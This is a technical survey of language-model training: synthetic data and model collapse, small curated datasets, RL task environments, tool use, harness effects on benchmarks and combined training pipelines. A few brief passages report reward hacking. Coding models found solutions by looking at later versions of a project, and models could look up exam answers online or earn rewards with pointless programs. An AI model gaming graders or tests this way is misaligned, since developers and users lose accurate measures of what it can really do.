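Much of this synthetic text will end up on the web and in the training data of later models. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) tested an extreme version of this in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They fine-tuned a 125-million-parameter model on Wikipedia text, had it write a new dataset, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process. Rare content disappeared first, and later models wrote nonsense. The ninth-generation model continued a prompt about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with differently coloured tails.

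Researchers call this model collapse. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) attributes it mainly to a steady loss of information about the real data. Each generation of models learns from a limited sample of the previous one's output, so later generations can't recover anything missing from that sample.

In the main experiment, each new dataset replaced the old one, but developers can keep their old data. When Shumailov and colleagues kept a random 10% of the original text in every generation, the model deteriorated only slightly.

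Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, worked out the difference for linear regression, a much simpler kind of model. Suppose that fitting the model once produces an error of e. If each generation trains only on the previous one's output, the errors add up, and after n generations the total is n · e. If all earlier data stay in the training set, the newest data make up only 1/n of it, and the error they add shrinks to e/n². The total is then

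e · (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

which never exceeds about 1.64e. After 100 generations, the error is 100e with replacement and 1.63e with accumulation.

Theorists still disagree about how widely this reassurance applies. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) extends it to a wider class of models under standard assumptions, even as the share of real data falls toward zero, but also constructs cases where accumulating data doesn't prevent a rapid collapse. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) warns that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse. *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) argues that a share of real data shown to be enough to prevent collapse is often mistaken for the minimum needed, when a smaller share may be enough. Researchers also define collapse differently. By some definitions, a model has collapsed if it is permanently a little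 worse than it would have been with only real data, which is a much smaller problem than getting worse with every generation.

The pre-training experiments are fairly reassuring about a single round of training on model-generated text. Niklaus and colleagues got better results than with DCLM-Baseline at every share of rewritten text from 10% to 90%. Kang and colleagues saw no deterioration with rewritten text, but mixtures that included model-written textbooks did show patterns that model collapse theory predicts. The difference makes sense because a rewritten page still carries facts from its human source, while a textbook written from a keyword contains only what the model already knew.

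### A thousand chosen examples

In post-training, a very small dataset can have a large effect. In *LIMO* (2025), Ye, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 817 carefully chosen mathematics problems with detailed solutions. The model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 16.5% to 57.1%.

Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues got a similar result in *s1* (2025), using the same starting model. From 59,000 questions they chose 1,000 that were hard, varied and well formatted, with reasoning traces from a Google model. They also trained on other selections from the same pool:

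| Training examples | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| 1,000 at random | 36.7% |
| 1,000 with the longest reasoning | 33.3% |
| 1,000 chosen for difficulty, variety and quality | 50.0% |
| All 59,000 | 53.3% |

Training on the chosen 1,000 examples did nearly as well as training on the whole pool, with about a fiftieth of the compute. But the chosen examples beat a random selection by only four problems. The two research groups also got different scores for the same starting model, 16.5% and 26.7%.

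The s1 team also found a simple way to make the model think for longer. When the model was about to end its reasoning, the software blocked the ending and added the word "Wait", and the model often went back and corrected a mistake. This raised the AIME score from 50.0% to 56.7%, or two more problems. Adding "Wait" more times helped little, and adding it too many times could send the model into a loop. The method also depends on the model's training, since a base model's score fell when Zhang and colleagues forced it to write "Wait" at fixed points.

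A thousand examples can't teach much mathematics, so the starting model must already have had most of the knowledge it needed. Ye and colleagues also argue that a few good demonstrations are enough once pre-training has supplied that knowledge. When they trained an older Qwen model of the same size on the same examples, it reached only about 10% on AIME. The reasoning traces came from strong reasoning models, so the method depends on those teacher models as well as a well-prepared student.

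Larger training sets still add more. Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *OpenThoughts*, ran more than 1,000 experiments to build an open set of 1.2 million reasoning examples. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on it scored 53% on AIME 2025, about 15 points more than the model of the same size that DeepSeek distilled from R1. Including many answers to each question helped, as did drawing questions from a few good sources instead of many. Discarding answers that failed a check did not clearly help. A small set seems to be enough to get a strong model to reason at length, while a smaller model benefits from far more examples.

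Strict selection can also have mixed effects on different skills. *ZGCM-1* (2026) compares two versions of one fine-tuning set:

| Filter | Examples | MATH-500 | BBH (varied reasoning) | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looser | 1.833 million | 77.6 | 65.1 | 68.0 |
| Stricter | 1.145 million | 75.4 | 68.6 | 68.8 |

The stricter filter cut the number of training examples by more than a third and left the average score about the same, but the looser filter gave better results in mathematics.

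### Tasks and simulated workplaces

RL requires problems for a model to attempt, rather than text for it to imitate. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI developers and their suppliers for Epoch AI around the start of 2026. A task consists of an instruction and a grader, which is usually a program or another model. The environment is whatever the model acts in, such as a folder of code, a copy of a shopping site or a spreadsheet program. For example, a model might have to make a table of revenue by region, which the grader would compare with a reference solution. One copy of a spreadsheet program can support hundreds of tasks.

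Mathematics and coding tasks came first, and demand is now growing for office work such as filing expenses and updating customer records. Suppliers have to get several things right:

- **The grader must be hard to cheat.** In coding tasks, models have found the solution by looking at later versions of the project. The people interviewed called this the most important test of quality.
- **The task must be hard but possible.** Because GRPO needs a mix of successes and failures, buyers often want a success rate of at least 2% to 3%, and may drop a task once the model solves it about 70% of the time.
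- **The copy must work.** One researcher complained of many useless environments built from faulty imitations of websites.

Most tasks cost $200 to $2,000 each, so 10,000 of them would cost $2 million to $20 million. Kourabi and Patel put the price of a copy of a website at about $20,000 and report that OpenAI bought hundreds of them. One of Barber and Denain's sources mentioned $300,000 for a good copy of a complex product such as Slack. Anthropic reportedly discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments in a year. Managing the experts who write the tasks and checking their work is harder than finding them, and this difficulty limits how fast suppliers can grow.

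The compute used to train on a task may cost more than the task itself. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* assumes 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens each at $15 per million tokens, which comes to $480. Using the task in five training runs brings the total to $2,400. Mechanize concludes that developers should pay more for good tasks, which would also benefit companies that build them. The estimate depends on the number of attempts. DeepSeek used 16 per problem for R1-Zero, which would reduce the total to $600.

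More tasks should help most where a model has begun to memorise the ones it has, as in Yue and colleagues' run on only 2,000 problems. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) separates three meanings of "scaling environments": collecting more attempts at the same tasks, writing more tasks under the same rules, and building new worlds with different rules. It argues that agents often fail when the rules change, which more practice in one world won't fix.

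There is some evidence that more varied training data helps. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) compares training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 25,000 real programming-contest problems with training it on 20,000 synthetic problems of four kinds, such as working out a program from examples of what it does. The model trained on the synthetic problems did better in mathematics, which neither set was meant to teach, and solved more programming problems within ten attempts. The two sets differed in origin as well as variety, so variety may not explain all of the improvement.

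For agents that use tools, *EnvScaler* (2026) reports gains from training in automatically generated environments. Fine-tuning three models on successful work in these environments raised average scores by 4 to 12 points on three tests, and RL raised them further. *EnvFactory* (2026) tests the effect of the number of environments by training Qwen3 models of three sizes with 50, 75 and 85 environments. Scores on multi-step tool use rose with each increase for all three sizes. The last gain was smaller, which EnvFactory's developers interpret as diminishing returns, but that step added only 10 environments, while the one before added 25. The range is also too narrow to predict the effect of thousands of environments. A better test would spread a fixed number of tasks over 10, 100 and 1,000 environments, then measure the trained models in environments they had not seen.

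## What does tool use add, and how is it learned?

A tool call lets a model hand part of a task to an ordinary program, which can calculate exactly, look up recent facts or change a file. How much this helps depends on the task, how well the model has learned to use the tool, and the harness that connects the model to the tool.

### The tool loop

A language model can only write text, so it uses a tool by writing a request in a format that the harness recognises. Feng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *ReTool*, describe a simple version for a code interpreter:

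1. The model reasons in ordinary text, then writes a short program between two markers.
2. When the closing marker appears, the harness pauses the model and runs the program in a sandbox, a closed-off environment where faulty code can do no damage.
3. The harness adds the program's output, or its error message, to the model's context, which is the text the model reads before it writes the next token.
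4. The model continues from there, and either writes another program or gives its final answer.

Suppose a user asks which starting number below one million takes the most steps to reach 1 under the rule "halve an even number; triple an odd number and add 1". Starting from 6, for example, the sequence runs 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1, which is eight steps. There is no known formula for the answer, and working through every starting number takes more than 100 million steps, which a model would need well over 100 million tokens to write out. With a code interpreter, the model writes about ten lines of code instead. The program runs in under a minute and adds only two numbers to the context, the starting number 837,799 and its step count, 524.

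The loop is the same for a search engine. In *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), the model writes a query and the harness returns three passages from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. The model can then search again, up to a fixed limit.

### From prompts to reinforcement learning

The simplest way to teach tool use is to describe the tool in the prompt, but this can work badly. Jin and colleagues tested two prompting methods that let a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model search as it reasoned. Across seven sets of factual questions, the model averaged 23.9% with one method and 20.6% with the other. The same model averaged 30.4% when the software instead searched once, using the question as the query, and put the results in the prompt.

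Toolformer (2023) learned from ordinary text with tool calls added. Its developers had a model insert possible calls, ran them, and kept the ones whose results made the following words easier to predict. They then fine-tuned the model on this text, using about 0.1% of the pre-training compute. Davidson and colleagues note that Toolformer, with 6.7 billion parameters, beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on questions about facts, arithmetic and dates. But it couldn't use the result of one call to write the next.

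Developers teach models longer sequences of tool calls by having them imitate whole sessions. Feng, Huang and colleagues created such sessions from existing reasoning traces by replacing calculations done by hand with code and its output, then discarding any trace that ended in a wrong answer. A model that imitates these sessions learns what tool use looks like, but it doesn't learn which calls would help with its own mistakes.

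The next stage is reinforcement learning (RL) over whole sessions. The model works on a problem, calls the tool as often as it likes, and gets a reward that depends only on the final answer. In ReTool the reward is +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. The researchers gave no reward for code that runs without errors, partly to reduce reward hacking, since a model could earn such a reward with pointless programs. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model:

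| Version of the model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 26.7% | not given |
| Imitation of sessions with code | 40.9% | 34.5% |
| RL with text only, 1,080 steps | 40.0% | 36.7% |
| RL with code, 400 steps | 67.0% | 49.3% |

The 27-point gap on AIME 2024 probably overstates what the interpreter adds. DAPO brought a Qwen2.5 base model of the same size to 50% on that contest with text alone, so the text-only baseline here was rather weak. The interpreter also shortened the average answer from about 10,000 tokens to 6,000 over the course of RL, even as the programs in it became nearly five times longer. By the end, the model used code on about 98% of problems and had begun to correct its own faulty programs.

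Search-R1 skipped imitation and applied RL directly, using questions from two of the seven sets. The 7-billion-parameter base model averaged 43.1%, compared with 27.6% after RL without search. The gain was smaller for a 3-billion-parameter model, whose best version averaged 33.6%, compared with 27.0% with one automatic search. *ReSearch* (2025) takes much the same approach, also without example reasoning.

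ReTool and Search-R1 leave the tool's output out of the training update. The model didn't write that text, so there is no reason to make it more or less probable. When Jin and colleagues included the retrieved passages in Search-R1's training update, its average score fell from 43.1% to 34.3%.

By 2026, developers were applying RL to agents with many tools at once, as in the EnvScaler and EnvFactory experiments on generated environments.

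### One reward for a long session

A session may contain dozens of tool calls and end in a single reward. GRPO gives every token in the session the same advantage, so if one of 20 calls returns a wrong figure and makes the final answer wrong, training also makes the 19 sensible calls less probable. As with single answers, such errors tend to average out over many samples, but long sessions take a lot of compute, so the developer can run fewer of them.

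An obvious remedy is to reward good behaviour along the way. Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, tried this with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that tended to reason in text and run code only at the end. They gave correct answers a small bonus for using code earlier, and training became unstable.

This happened because GRPO magnifies small differences in reward, as it can with rubrics. Suppose all four answers in a group earn 1 for being correct, plus bonuses of +0.03, +0.01, −0.01 and −0.03. Subtracting the mean reward removes the 1 and leaves only the bonuses. Dividing by the standard deviation, about 0.022, turns them into advantages of +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Training then pushes the model away from two correct answers because they used code slightly later than the other two.

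Lin and Xu fixed this by calculating the advantage from correctness alone, then adding an adjustment for early code, limited so that a correct answer always keeps a positive advantage. Training stayed stable. The model wrote its first program after about 1,000 tokens instead of 4,000 and ran code 3.3 times per problem instead of 1.3, but its accuracy on AIME 2025 didn't measurably change. Training a model to use a tool more doesn't necessarily make it better at the task, which is a good argument for rewarding the result.

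### Solutions too long to write out

Lin and Xu also argue mathematically that tools extend what a model can do. They count a strategy as feasible if the model has some chance of carrying it out within a token limit that covers the prompt, the model's own text and everything the tools return. They prove that for any token limit, there are problems large enough that a code interpreter gives the model feasible strategies it would otherwise lack.

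The proof has two parts. First, a model with an interpreter doesn't have to use it, so every strategy that is feasible without the tool remains feasible with it. Second, a program that repeats a step N times takes about as many tokens for N = 10 million as for N = 10, while writing out the steps takes more tokens as N grows and eventually exceeds any limit. In the example of the halving and tripling rule, the program fits easily within the 16,384 tokens that Lin and Xu allowed their models, while the written steps would take thousands of times that many.

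The theorem is correct, but it only compares ways of carrying out the same algorithm, and a model without an interpreter may find a different one. For example, a short formula gives the sum of the numbers from 1 to 10 million, so the model doesn't need to add them one by one. The theorem also doesn't show that the model will think of the right program, or that the program will finish in a reasonable time. The token saving disappears if the data have to pass through the context. A single line of code can solve 1,000 equations in 1,000 unknowns, but it only saves tokens if the million coefficients are already in a file.

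The experiments are therefore more informative. Lin and Xu trained their Qwen3 model with RL and an interpreter on 10,000 mathematics problems. They compared it with the text-only model on 512 of the hardest problems in the Omni-MATH collection, with 256 attempts at each. The model with the interpreter solved about 79 problems (15.4% of the set) that the text-only model never solved, and failed on about 9 (1.8%) that the text-only model did solve. In the experiments by Yue and colleagues, base models caught up with RL-trained ones when given enough attempts. Here the text-only model stayed behind through 256 attempts, which is decent evidence that an interpreter can take a model past a limit that RL on text alone may not overcome.

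To test whether the gain came only from problems that amount to a long calculation, Lin and Xu had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rate how far each problem could be solved by a standard algorithm. The gain was largest on the most algorithmic problems, but the interpreter still raised the share of problems solved within 256 attempts by about 9 percentage points on those that depended mostly on insight. In the transcripts, the model often used code to test a guess on many cases before it tried to prove anything. On other problems, it used reasoning to narrow the possibilities to a finite set, then had a program search them.

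### Scores with and without tools

ReTool's comparison combines two effects, because one model trained with an interpreter and the other without. Developers of frontier models sometimes publish a cleaner comparison, in which the same finished model takes the same test with and without tools. The most common test for this is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult questions from many academic fields, including mathematics and the sciences. The table combines scores that R&D World (2026) collected from the developers' own documents with scores from Anthropic that the AI company Vellum reproduces:

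| Model | Without tools | With tools | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 41.4% | 52.2% | 10.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.8% | 57.9% | 8.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56.6% | 63.6% | 7.0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% | 7.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 57.8% | 63.8% | 6.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 59.0% | 64.5% | 5.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60.9% | 65.0% | 4.1 |

The gap gets smaller as the models get better, even relative to the number of errors left to fix. Tools cut GPT-5.5's errors by 18%, but Fable 5.1's by only about 10%. Newer models may already know more of what a search would find. The questions still unsolved at 65% may also be ones that tools don't help with or whose official answers are wrong.

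*Humanity's Last Exam*, a page summarising how Anthropic tested Mythos Preview, lists the tools as web search, page fetching, code execution and a system that condenses the context every 50,000 tokens, up to a total of 3 million. Some of the gap may therefore come from having room to work for longer. To keep the model from scoring by finding the answers online, Anthropic blocked websites known to discuss the exam, had another model read every transcript, and marked an answer wrong if the model had looked it up.

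These gaps of 4 to 11 points are much smaller than ReTool's, partly because most of the exam's questions require expert knowledge and reasoning rather than long calculations. Frontier mathematics tests are becoming too easy to show a large gap. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath. For work that consists of using tools, such as editing a company's spreadsheets, there is no tool-free score for comparison.

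### How much the harness matters

Two harnesses can give very different results with the same model. The clearest example is OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which ARC Prize tested with two harnesses in September 2026 on its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. The benchmark is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains how the harnesses differ. The standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model selects. The adapted harness also preserves the model's internal reasoning between requests, in a form that outsiders can't read, and condenses long sessions so that the model can reuse earlier work.

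| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | Adapted harness | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

More reasoning helped a lot with the standard harness but made almost no difference with the adapted one, which was also cheaper at every reasoning level. A likely explanation is that the model had to keep working out things it had already understood when it used the standard harness.

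TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports that in November, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to reach 100% on ARC-AGI-3. It used a harness adapted for OpenAI's models. With the standard harness, it scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). On the standard harness, the new version therefore beat the best earlier score by 7.6 points, and changing the harness added another 29.7.

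People disagree about whether to credit such a gap to the model. OpenAI presented 99.9% as GPT-6 Astra's score, while Constantin (2026) credits the harness in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*. OpenAI has a fair point, because the adapted harness contains no knowledge of the games. Every rule and plan comes from the model, and nobody would test a person's skill at a game by erasing most of their memory after each move. But the extra 37 points didn't come from any change to the model's parameters, and a rival model run only on the standard harness would be at an unfair disadvantage in a comparison.

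I think the score measures the model and harness together, and which figure to use depends on the question. Someone comparing two models should run both on the same harness, or give each the best one available. Someone deciding whether to buy a product should look at the score with that product's harness. To find out how much of the 99.9% depends on this particular model, ARC Prize could run older models with harnesses that preserve their reasoning in the same way. If the older models also jumped to near 100%, most of the improvement would be due to the harness. If they stayed low, the harness would only be allowing a strong model to use abilities it already had.

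### Long sessions

More tool use doesn't always lead to better results, especially in long projects. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) tested agents on five research projects taken from award-winning machine-learning papers of 2025. For each project, the agent got the paper's data, its scoring programs and the older methods the paper had improved on, but not the paper's own method. The agent had to invent a better method and show that it worked. The main agent used GPT-5, with a limit of 12 hours and $10 in model fees per run.

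The agent beat the best older method in only one of 15 runs, although in that run it also beat the paper's own method. Its scores mostly stopped improving after about nine hours. When the researchers gave the best run on each project another 12 hours and another $10, the agent spent much of the time on retries, and the results didn't improve. The agent also didn't beat the older methods when it was given a hint describing the main idea of the paper's method, so carrying out an idea seems to have been harder for it than finding one.

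Runs with more tool calls per token tended to score lower, with a correlation of −0.47. The call rate therefore accounts statistically for about a fifth of the variance in scores (0.47² ≈ 0.22). The tool calls may not have caused the lower scores, because an agent that is already stuck will make many quick calls as it retries and debugs. Still, the correlation suggests that a high call rate is a warning sign and that developers shouldn't treat it as a measure of progress.

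About 85% of the agent's calls ran without an error. Silent failures wasted more time than errors did, because an error message at least shows that something has gone wrong. In one run, the agent checked on a stalled training job for more than 55 messages while the log repeated the same line.

A new tool can make an agent worse. The researchers gave the GPT-5 agent a way to run several experiments at once, which should have saved time. On one project it started three experiments, saw empty logs, assumed they had failed and cancelled all three after 52 minutes. Its average score across the five projects, where 1 means matching the published method, was 0.13 with the tool and 0.39 without it. The agent had only one run per project with the tool, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but the transcripts show that it didn't know how to use the tool.

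GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and models have become much better at long tasks since then. The nine-hour figure describes one agent from that period and isn't a limit on today's models.

### How far a model can trust what a tool returns

A search engine may return text that is irrelevant, out of date or false, without marking it as such. Jin and colleagues list irrelevant passages as a known problem with search, and in some of their own results, scores were lower with search. On Bamboogle, a small set of questions that require combining two facts, their 3-billion-parameter base model scored 22.4% after RL without search and 8.8% after RL with it. The 7-billion-parameter model did better with search, scoring 43.2% compared with 29.6% without it. A small model may be more easily misled by irrelevant passages, or less able to split the question into useful searches.

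Wikipedia is also a much cleaner source than the open web, where pages contain adverts, mistakes and deliberate deception. A model rewarded for its final answer learns to be careful with sources only if its training searches sometimes return bad ones.

A code interpreter is more reliable, because it returns exactly what the program computed. The remaining risk is that the model wrote the wrong program. If the model misread "below one million" as "below ten million", the interpreter would return the result for ten million.

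Proof checkers such as Lean give the strictest feedback, because they accept a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. A model can therefore keep revising a failed proof without the risk that a false one will be accepted. The same check can supply the reward for RL. However, *Autoformalizer with Tool Feedback* (2025) points out that the checker can't check whether the formal statement means what the mathematician intended. In Lean, for example, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, because negative numbers aren't natural numbers. Someone who forgets this can end up with a valid proof of a different theorem from the one they intended.

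This is less of a problem when the statement is short and the proof is long, because a person can check the statement and leave the proof to the machine. For example, Fermat's Last Theorem (no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2) takes one line to state in Lean, but its known proof is very long. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the new models took 30 hours to put that proof into formal, checkable form.

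## Do the gains add up when the methods are combined?

Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, and each of two methods, used alone, corrects 20 of the 40 errors. The score with both methods depends on which errors each one corrects:

| Errors the two methods correct | Errors left | Combined score |
|---|---|---|
| The same 20 | 20 | 80 |
| 20 each, independently of each other | 10 | 90 |
| A different 20 each | 0 | 100 |

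In the middle row, the second method corrects half of the 20 errors that the first one left.

When methods are independent, their compute-equivalent gains multiply. Combining their reductions in error rate gives a slightly different result. In the invented family of models from the first section, which scored 50% at 10²⁵ FLOP, 73% at 10²⁶ and 88% at 10²⁷, two independent tenfold gains would lift the smallest model to 88%. Each method alone would cut that model's error rate from 50% to 27%. If each removed the same share of errors when the two were combined, the error rate would be 27 × 27 / 50 = 14.6%, for a score of 85%.

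Methods can also produce a larger gain together than the sum of their separate gains. For example, a model benefits little from a search engine if it has never learned to search, and it can't use that training without one.

### DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek built R1 in four stages:

1. It fine-tuned its base model on a few thousand starter examples of readable reasoning, because R1-Zero's answers often mixed languages and were hard to follow.
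2. It ran reinforcement learning (RL) on problems with checkable answers.
3. It sampled answers from the resulting model, kept the correct and readable ones, added material on other subjects, and fine-tuned the base model afresh on the resulting 800,000 examples.
4. It ran RL again, this time on general requests as well.

The second and fourth stages are reasoning training. The first and third improve the data, and the third is also distillation, from an unfinished R1 into its successor. No stage taught the model to use tools. DeepSeek's own scores show what each stage added:

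| Version | AIME 2024 | ArenaHard (open-ended requests) | IF-Eval (following instructions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero, RL alone | 77.9% | 53.6% | 46.6% |
| After stage 1 | 59.0% | 77.0% | 71.7% |
| After stage 2 | 74.0% | 73.2% | 72.0% |
| After stage 3 | 78.1% | 75.6% | 78.1% |
| After stage 4 (R1) | 79.8% | 92.3% | 83.3% |

In mathematics, the gains hardly add up. R1's base model scored 15.6% on AIME. Starter examples alone raised that by 43 points and RL alone by 62, but starter examples followed by RL raised it by only 58. The comparison isn't exact, because R1's first round of RL also rewarded the model for keeping to one language, which slightly lowered its scores. The starter examples also came largely from R1-Zero's own answers, tidied up, so part of their 43-point gain came from RL.

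The model from DeepSeek's full pipeline beat R1-Zero by less than one problem on the AIME math exam, but by almost 40 points on open-ended requests. Combining the methods therefore made the model more broadly useful, with little improvement in math.

### Qwen3 and Olmo 3

Alibaba's largest Qwen3 models also went through four stages. The first trained them on examples of long reasoning, and the second used RL on about 4,000 checkable problems, which raised the largest model's AIME 2024 score from 70.1% to 85.1% in 170 steps. The third taught the models to answer with or without reasoning, and the fourth used RL on more than 20 kinds of task, including tool use. On the 32-billion-parameter model, the last two stages raised a tool-use score by more than 20 points but lowered the AIME score by about two. Alibaba suspected that the broader training had reduced the model's specialised ability.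 It trained the smaller Qwen3 models by distillation instead of repeating all four stages.

Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, leans more heavily on other companies' models. *Olmo 3* (2025) sets out a sequence of supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and RL. For the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) gives the size of each stage:

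- **Fine-tuning** used about 2.3 million reasoning traces from Alibaba's QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, which makes it distillation.
- **Preference tuning** used about 200,000 pairs of a better and a worse answer.
- **RL** used about 105,000 problems.

The finished model had gained most of its skill at competition mathematics by the end of the first stage, and the other two stages added a few points each. RL made more difference to how well the model followed detailed instructions. The traces in the first stage came from models that had learned through RL, so the small gain from the RL stage doesn't show that RL is weak at mathematics. The Allen Institute also ran RL directly on the base model, which gives outsiders a version without the first two stages to compare.

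### Specialists merged into one model

By 2026, many developers had stopped relying on a single RL run to teach a model everything. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes how DeepSeek trained more than ten specialists, each with separate fine-tuning and GRPO, then merged them by on-policy distillation, which replaced the previous model's mixed RL stage. The pipeline uses all four methods. DeepSeek refined its pre-training data and added examples of agents at work, trained the specialists to reason at several levels of effort, gave them tools in sandboxes, and distilled the results into one student.

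DeepSeek compared the teachers' probabilities with the student's for each of the roughly 128,000 tokens in the vocabulary, because comparing them only for the token the student wrote gave erratic updates. It reports that merging avoids the losses that mixed RL often causes. No comparison has been published, so the best evidence for the change is still the 42% reduction in compute that Liu and colleagues measured on a small model.

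Moonshot's Kimi K3 follows nearly the same plan, with nine specialists, one for each combination of three fields (general, agentic and coding) and three levels of effort. The newsletter genaiassembling, in *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, adds that Moonshot created 51.2 million sandboxes for training and evaluation. Smaller projects also use specialists, with seven in *Motif 3* (2026) and five in *KAT-Coder-V2 Technical Report* (2026).

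Merging can go wrong in at least two ways. *Open-MOPD* (2026) studies how one field can crowd out another when their answers differ in length. If a batch has equal numbers of 10,000-token coding answers and 500-token replies, coding supplies 95% of the tokens the teachers mark. The student can also forget things that no specialist covers. According to *Branch and Consolidate* (2026), Nvidia guarded against this in Nemotron 3 Ultra by using an earlier checkpoint of the student as one more teacher.

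Ordinary merging also tends to produce a model no better than the specialists it combines. *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) tested a method for exceeding that limit, using four specialists trained from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model. A single student model learns from automatically checked answers, as in RL, and the method amplifies the part of each update that points in the same direction as the specialist's own training. The student averaged 58.8, compared with 44.7 for the specialists and 47.7 for mixed RL, and it beat every specialist at its own task.

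Mixed RL did better than the specialists' average here, but in Liu and colleagues' experiments it never matched the merged models. Whether combining subjects in a single RL run helps or hurts probably depends on the subjects and on how long the run lasts.

### Joining RL and distillation in one update

In *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) combined RL, which checks the final answer, with distillation, which scores every token. Adding the two training signals together worked badly. Their alternative keeps the RL reward and uses the teacher only to divide it among the tokens of a correct answer.

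For each token, the method divides the teacher's probability by the student's. Suppose a correct answer has three tokens with ratios of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.1. The teacher gives all three a lower probability than the student does, which is common for text the student generated. The method therefore divides each ratio by their geometric mean, 0.317, which gives weights of 2.52, 1.26 and 0.32. If the answer's advantage is +1, the token with the highest ratio gets +2.52 and the one with the lowest gets +0.32.

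Wrong answers keep the plain RL penalty. If the method weighted wrong answers too, the tokens the teacher prefers would get the largest penalties, and the student would learn to avoid them. Removing this exception lowered the average score of a 4-billion-parameter student by 8.8 points.

They trained three students on mathematics problems, with an 8-billion-parameter teacher that had been through GRPO and averaged 59.0 on ten mathematics tests. The last column below applies the error arithmetic from the start of this section to the separate gains from RL and distillation:

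| Student | Start | Distillation | RL | Both signals added | Joint method | If the gains were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 46.3 | 56.0 | 57.4 | 56.4 | 59.0 | 65.1 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 39.9 | 44.8 | 44.8 | 44.9 | 46.5 | 49.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 student, 1.5 billion | 31.7 | 35.3 | 36.9 | 36.5 | 40.0 | 40.2 |

For the two Qwen3 students, RL and distillation seem to fix mostly the same errors, and the joint method beats RL alone by less than two points. For the weakest student, which also reasoned least like the teacher, the joint result is almost as high as it would be if the two gains were independent. Adding the two signals together never helped much, and it did worse than RL alone for two of the three students. Wang and colleagues think that distillation quickly pulls the student close to the teacher and then keeps it there when RL would move it further.

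The joint method also did better on code, although all the training problems were mathematics. The 4-billion-parameter student scored 56.0% on LiveCodeBench with the joint method, compared with 52.8% with RL alone and 53.1% with distillation alone. But the joint method uses more compute than RL because the teacher must process every token the student generates. Based on Liu and colleagues' calculations of compute per token, an 8-billion-parameter teacher adds about 40% to the compute of GRPO for a student of this size, so a fair comparison would give plain RL about 40% more training.

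### A teacher for problems the model never solves

GRPO learns nothing from a problem when every attempt fails, so a teacher should be most useful there. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, use one only on problems near the edge of what the model can do. Each round has three steps:

1. The model tries each training problem up to 256 times, in three separate runs. The researchers sort the problems by how many attempts it takes to get the first correct answer.
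2. They pick 10 problems that took just over 32 attempts and 10 that the model only just failed to solve within 256. A teacher writes worked solutions to these 20, and the model imitates them.
3. The model trains with ordinary GRPO on a range of problems chosen to include some it can already solve occasionally, so that enough groups contain both right and wrong answers.

After three rounds, the researchers tested five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on two years of the AIME and on MATH-500. The share of problems solved within 256 attempts rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the starting models. Ordinary RL lowered that share by 0.5 points, in line with what Yue and colleagues had found.

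Sixty worked solutions can't contain much mathematics, so their main effect was probably to give the model a few habits that sometimes succeed on hard problems, which RL could then make common. Ordinary RL and the full method differ in both the choice of problems and the teacher's help, so the 10-point gap between them reflects both. Sorting the problems also takes a lot of compute, with up to 768 attempts per problem before training starts, compared with the 8 or 16 that GRPO usually makes.

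### Longer reasoning together with tools

DeepSeek tested V4 on Humanity's Last Exam at two levels of reasoning effort, each with and without web search and a code interpreter. That gives the four versions needed to see whether two gains overlap:

| | V4-Pro | V4-Flash (smaller) |
|---|---|---|
| High effort | 34.5% | 29.4% |
| Maximum effort | 37.7% | 34.8% |
| High effort with tools | 44.7% | 40.3% |
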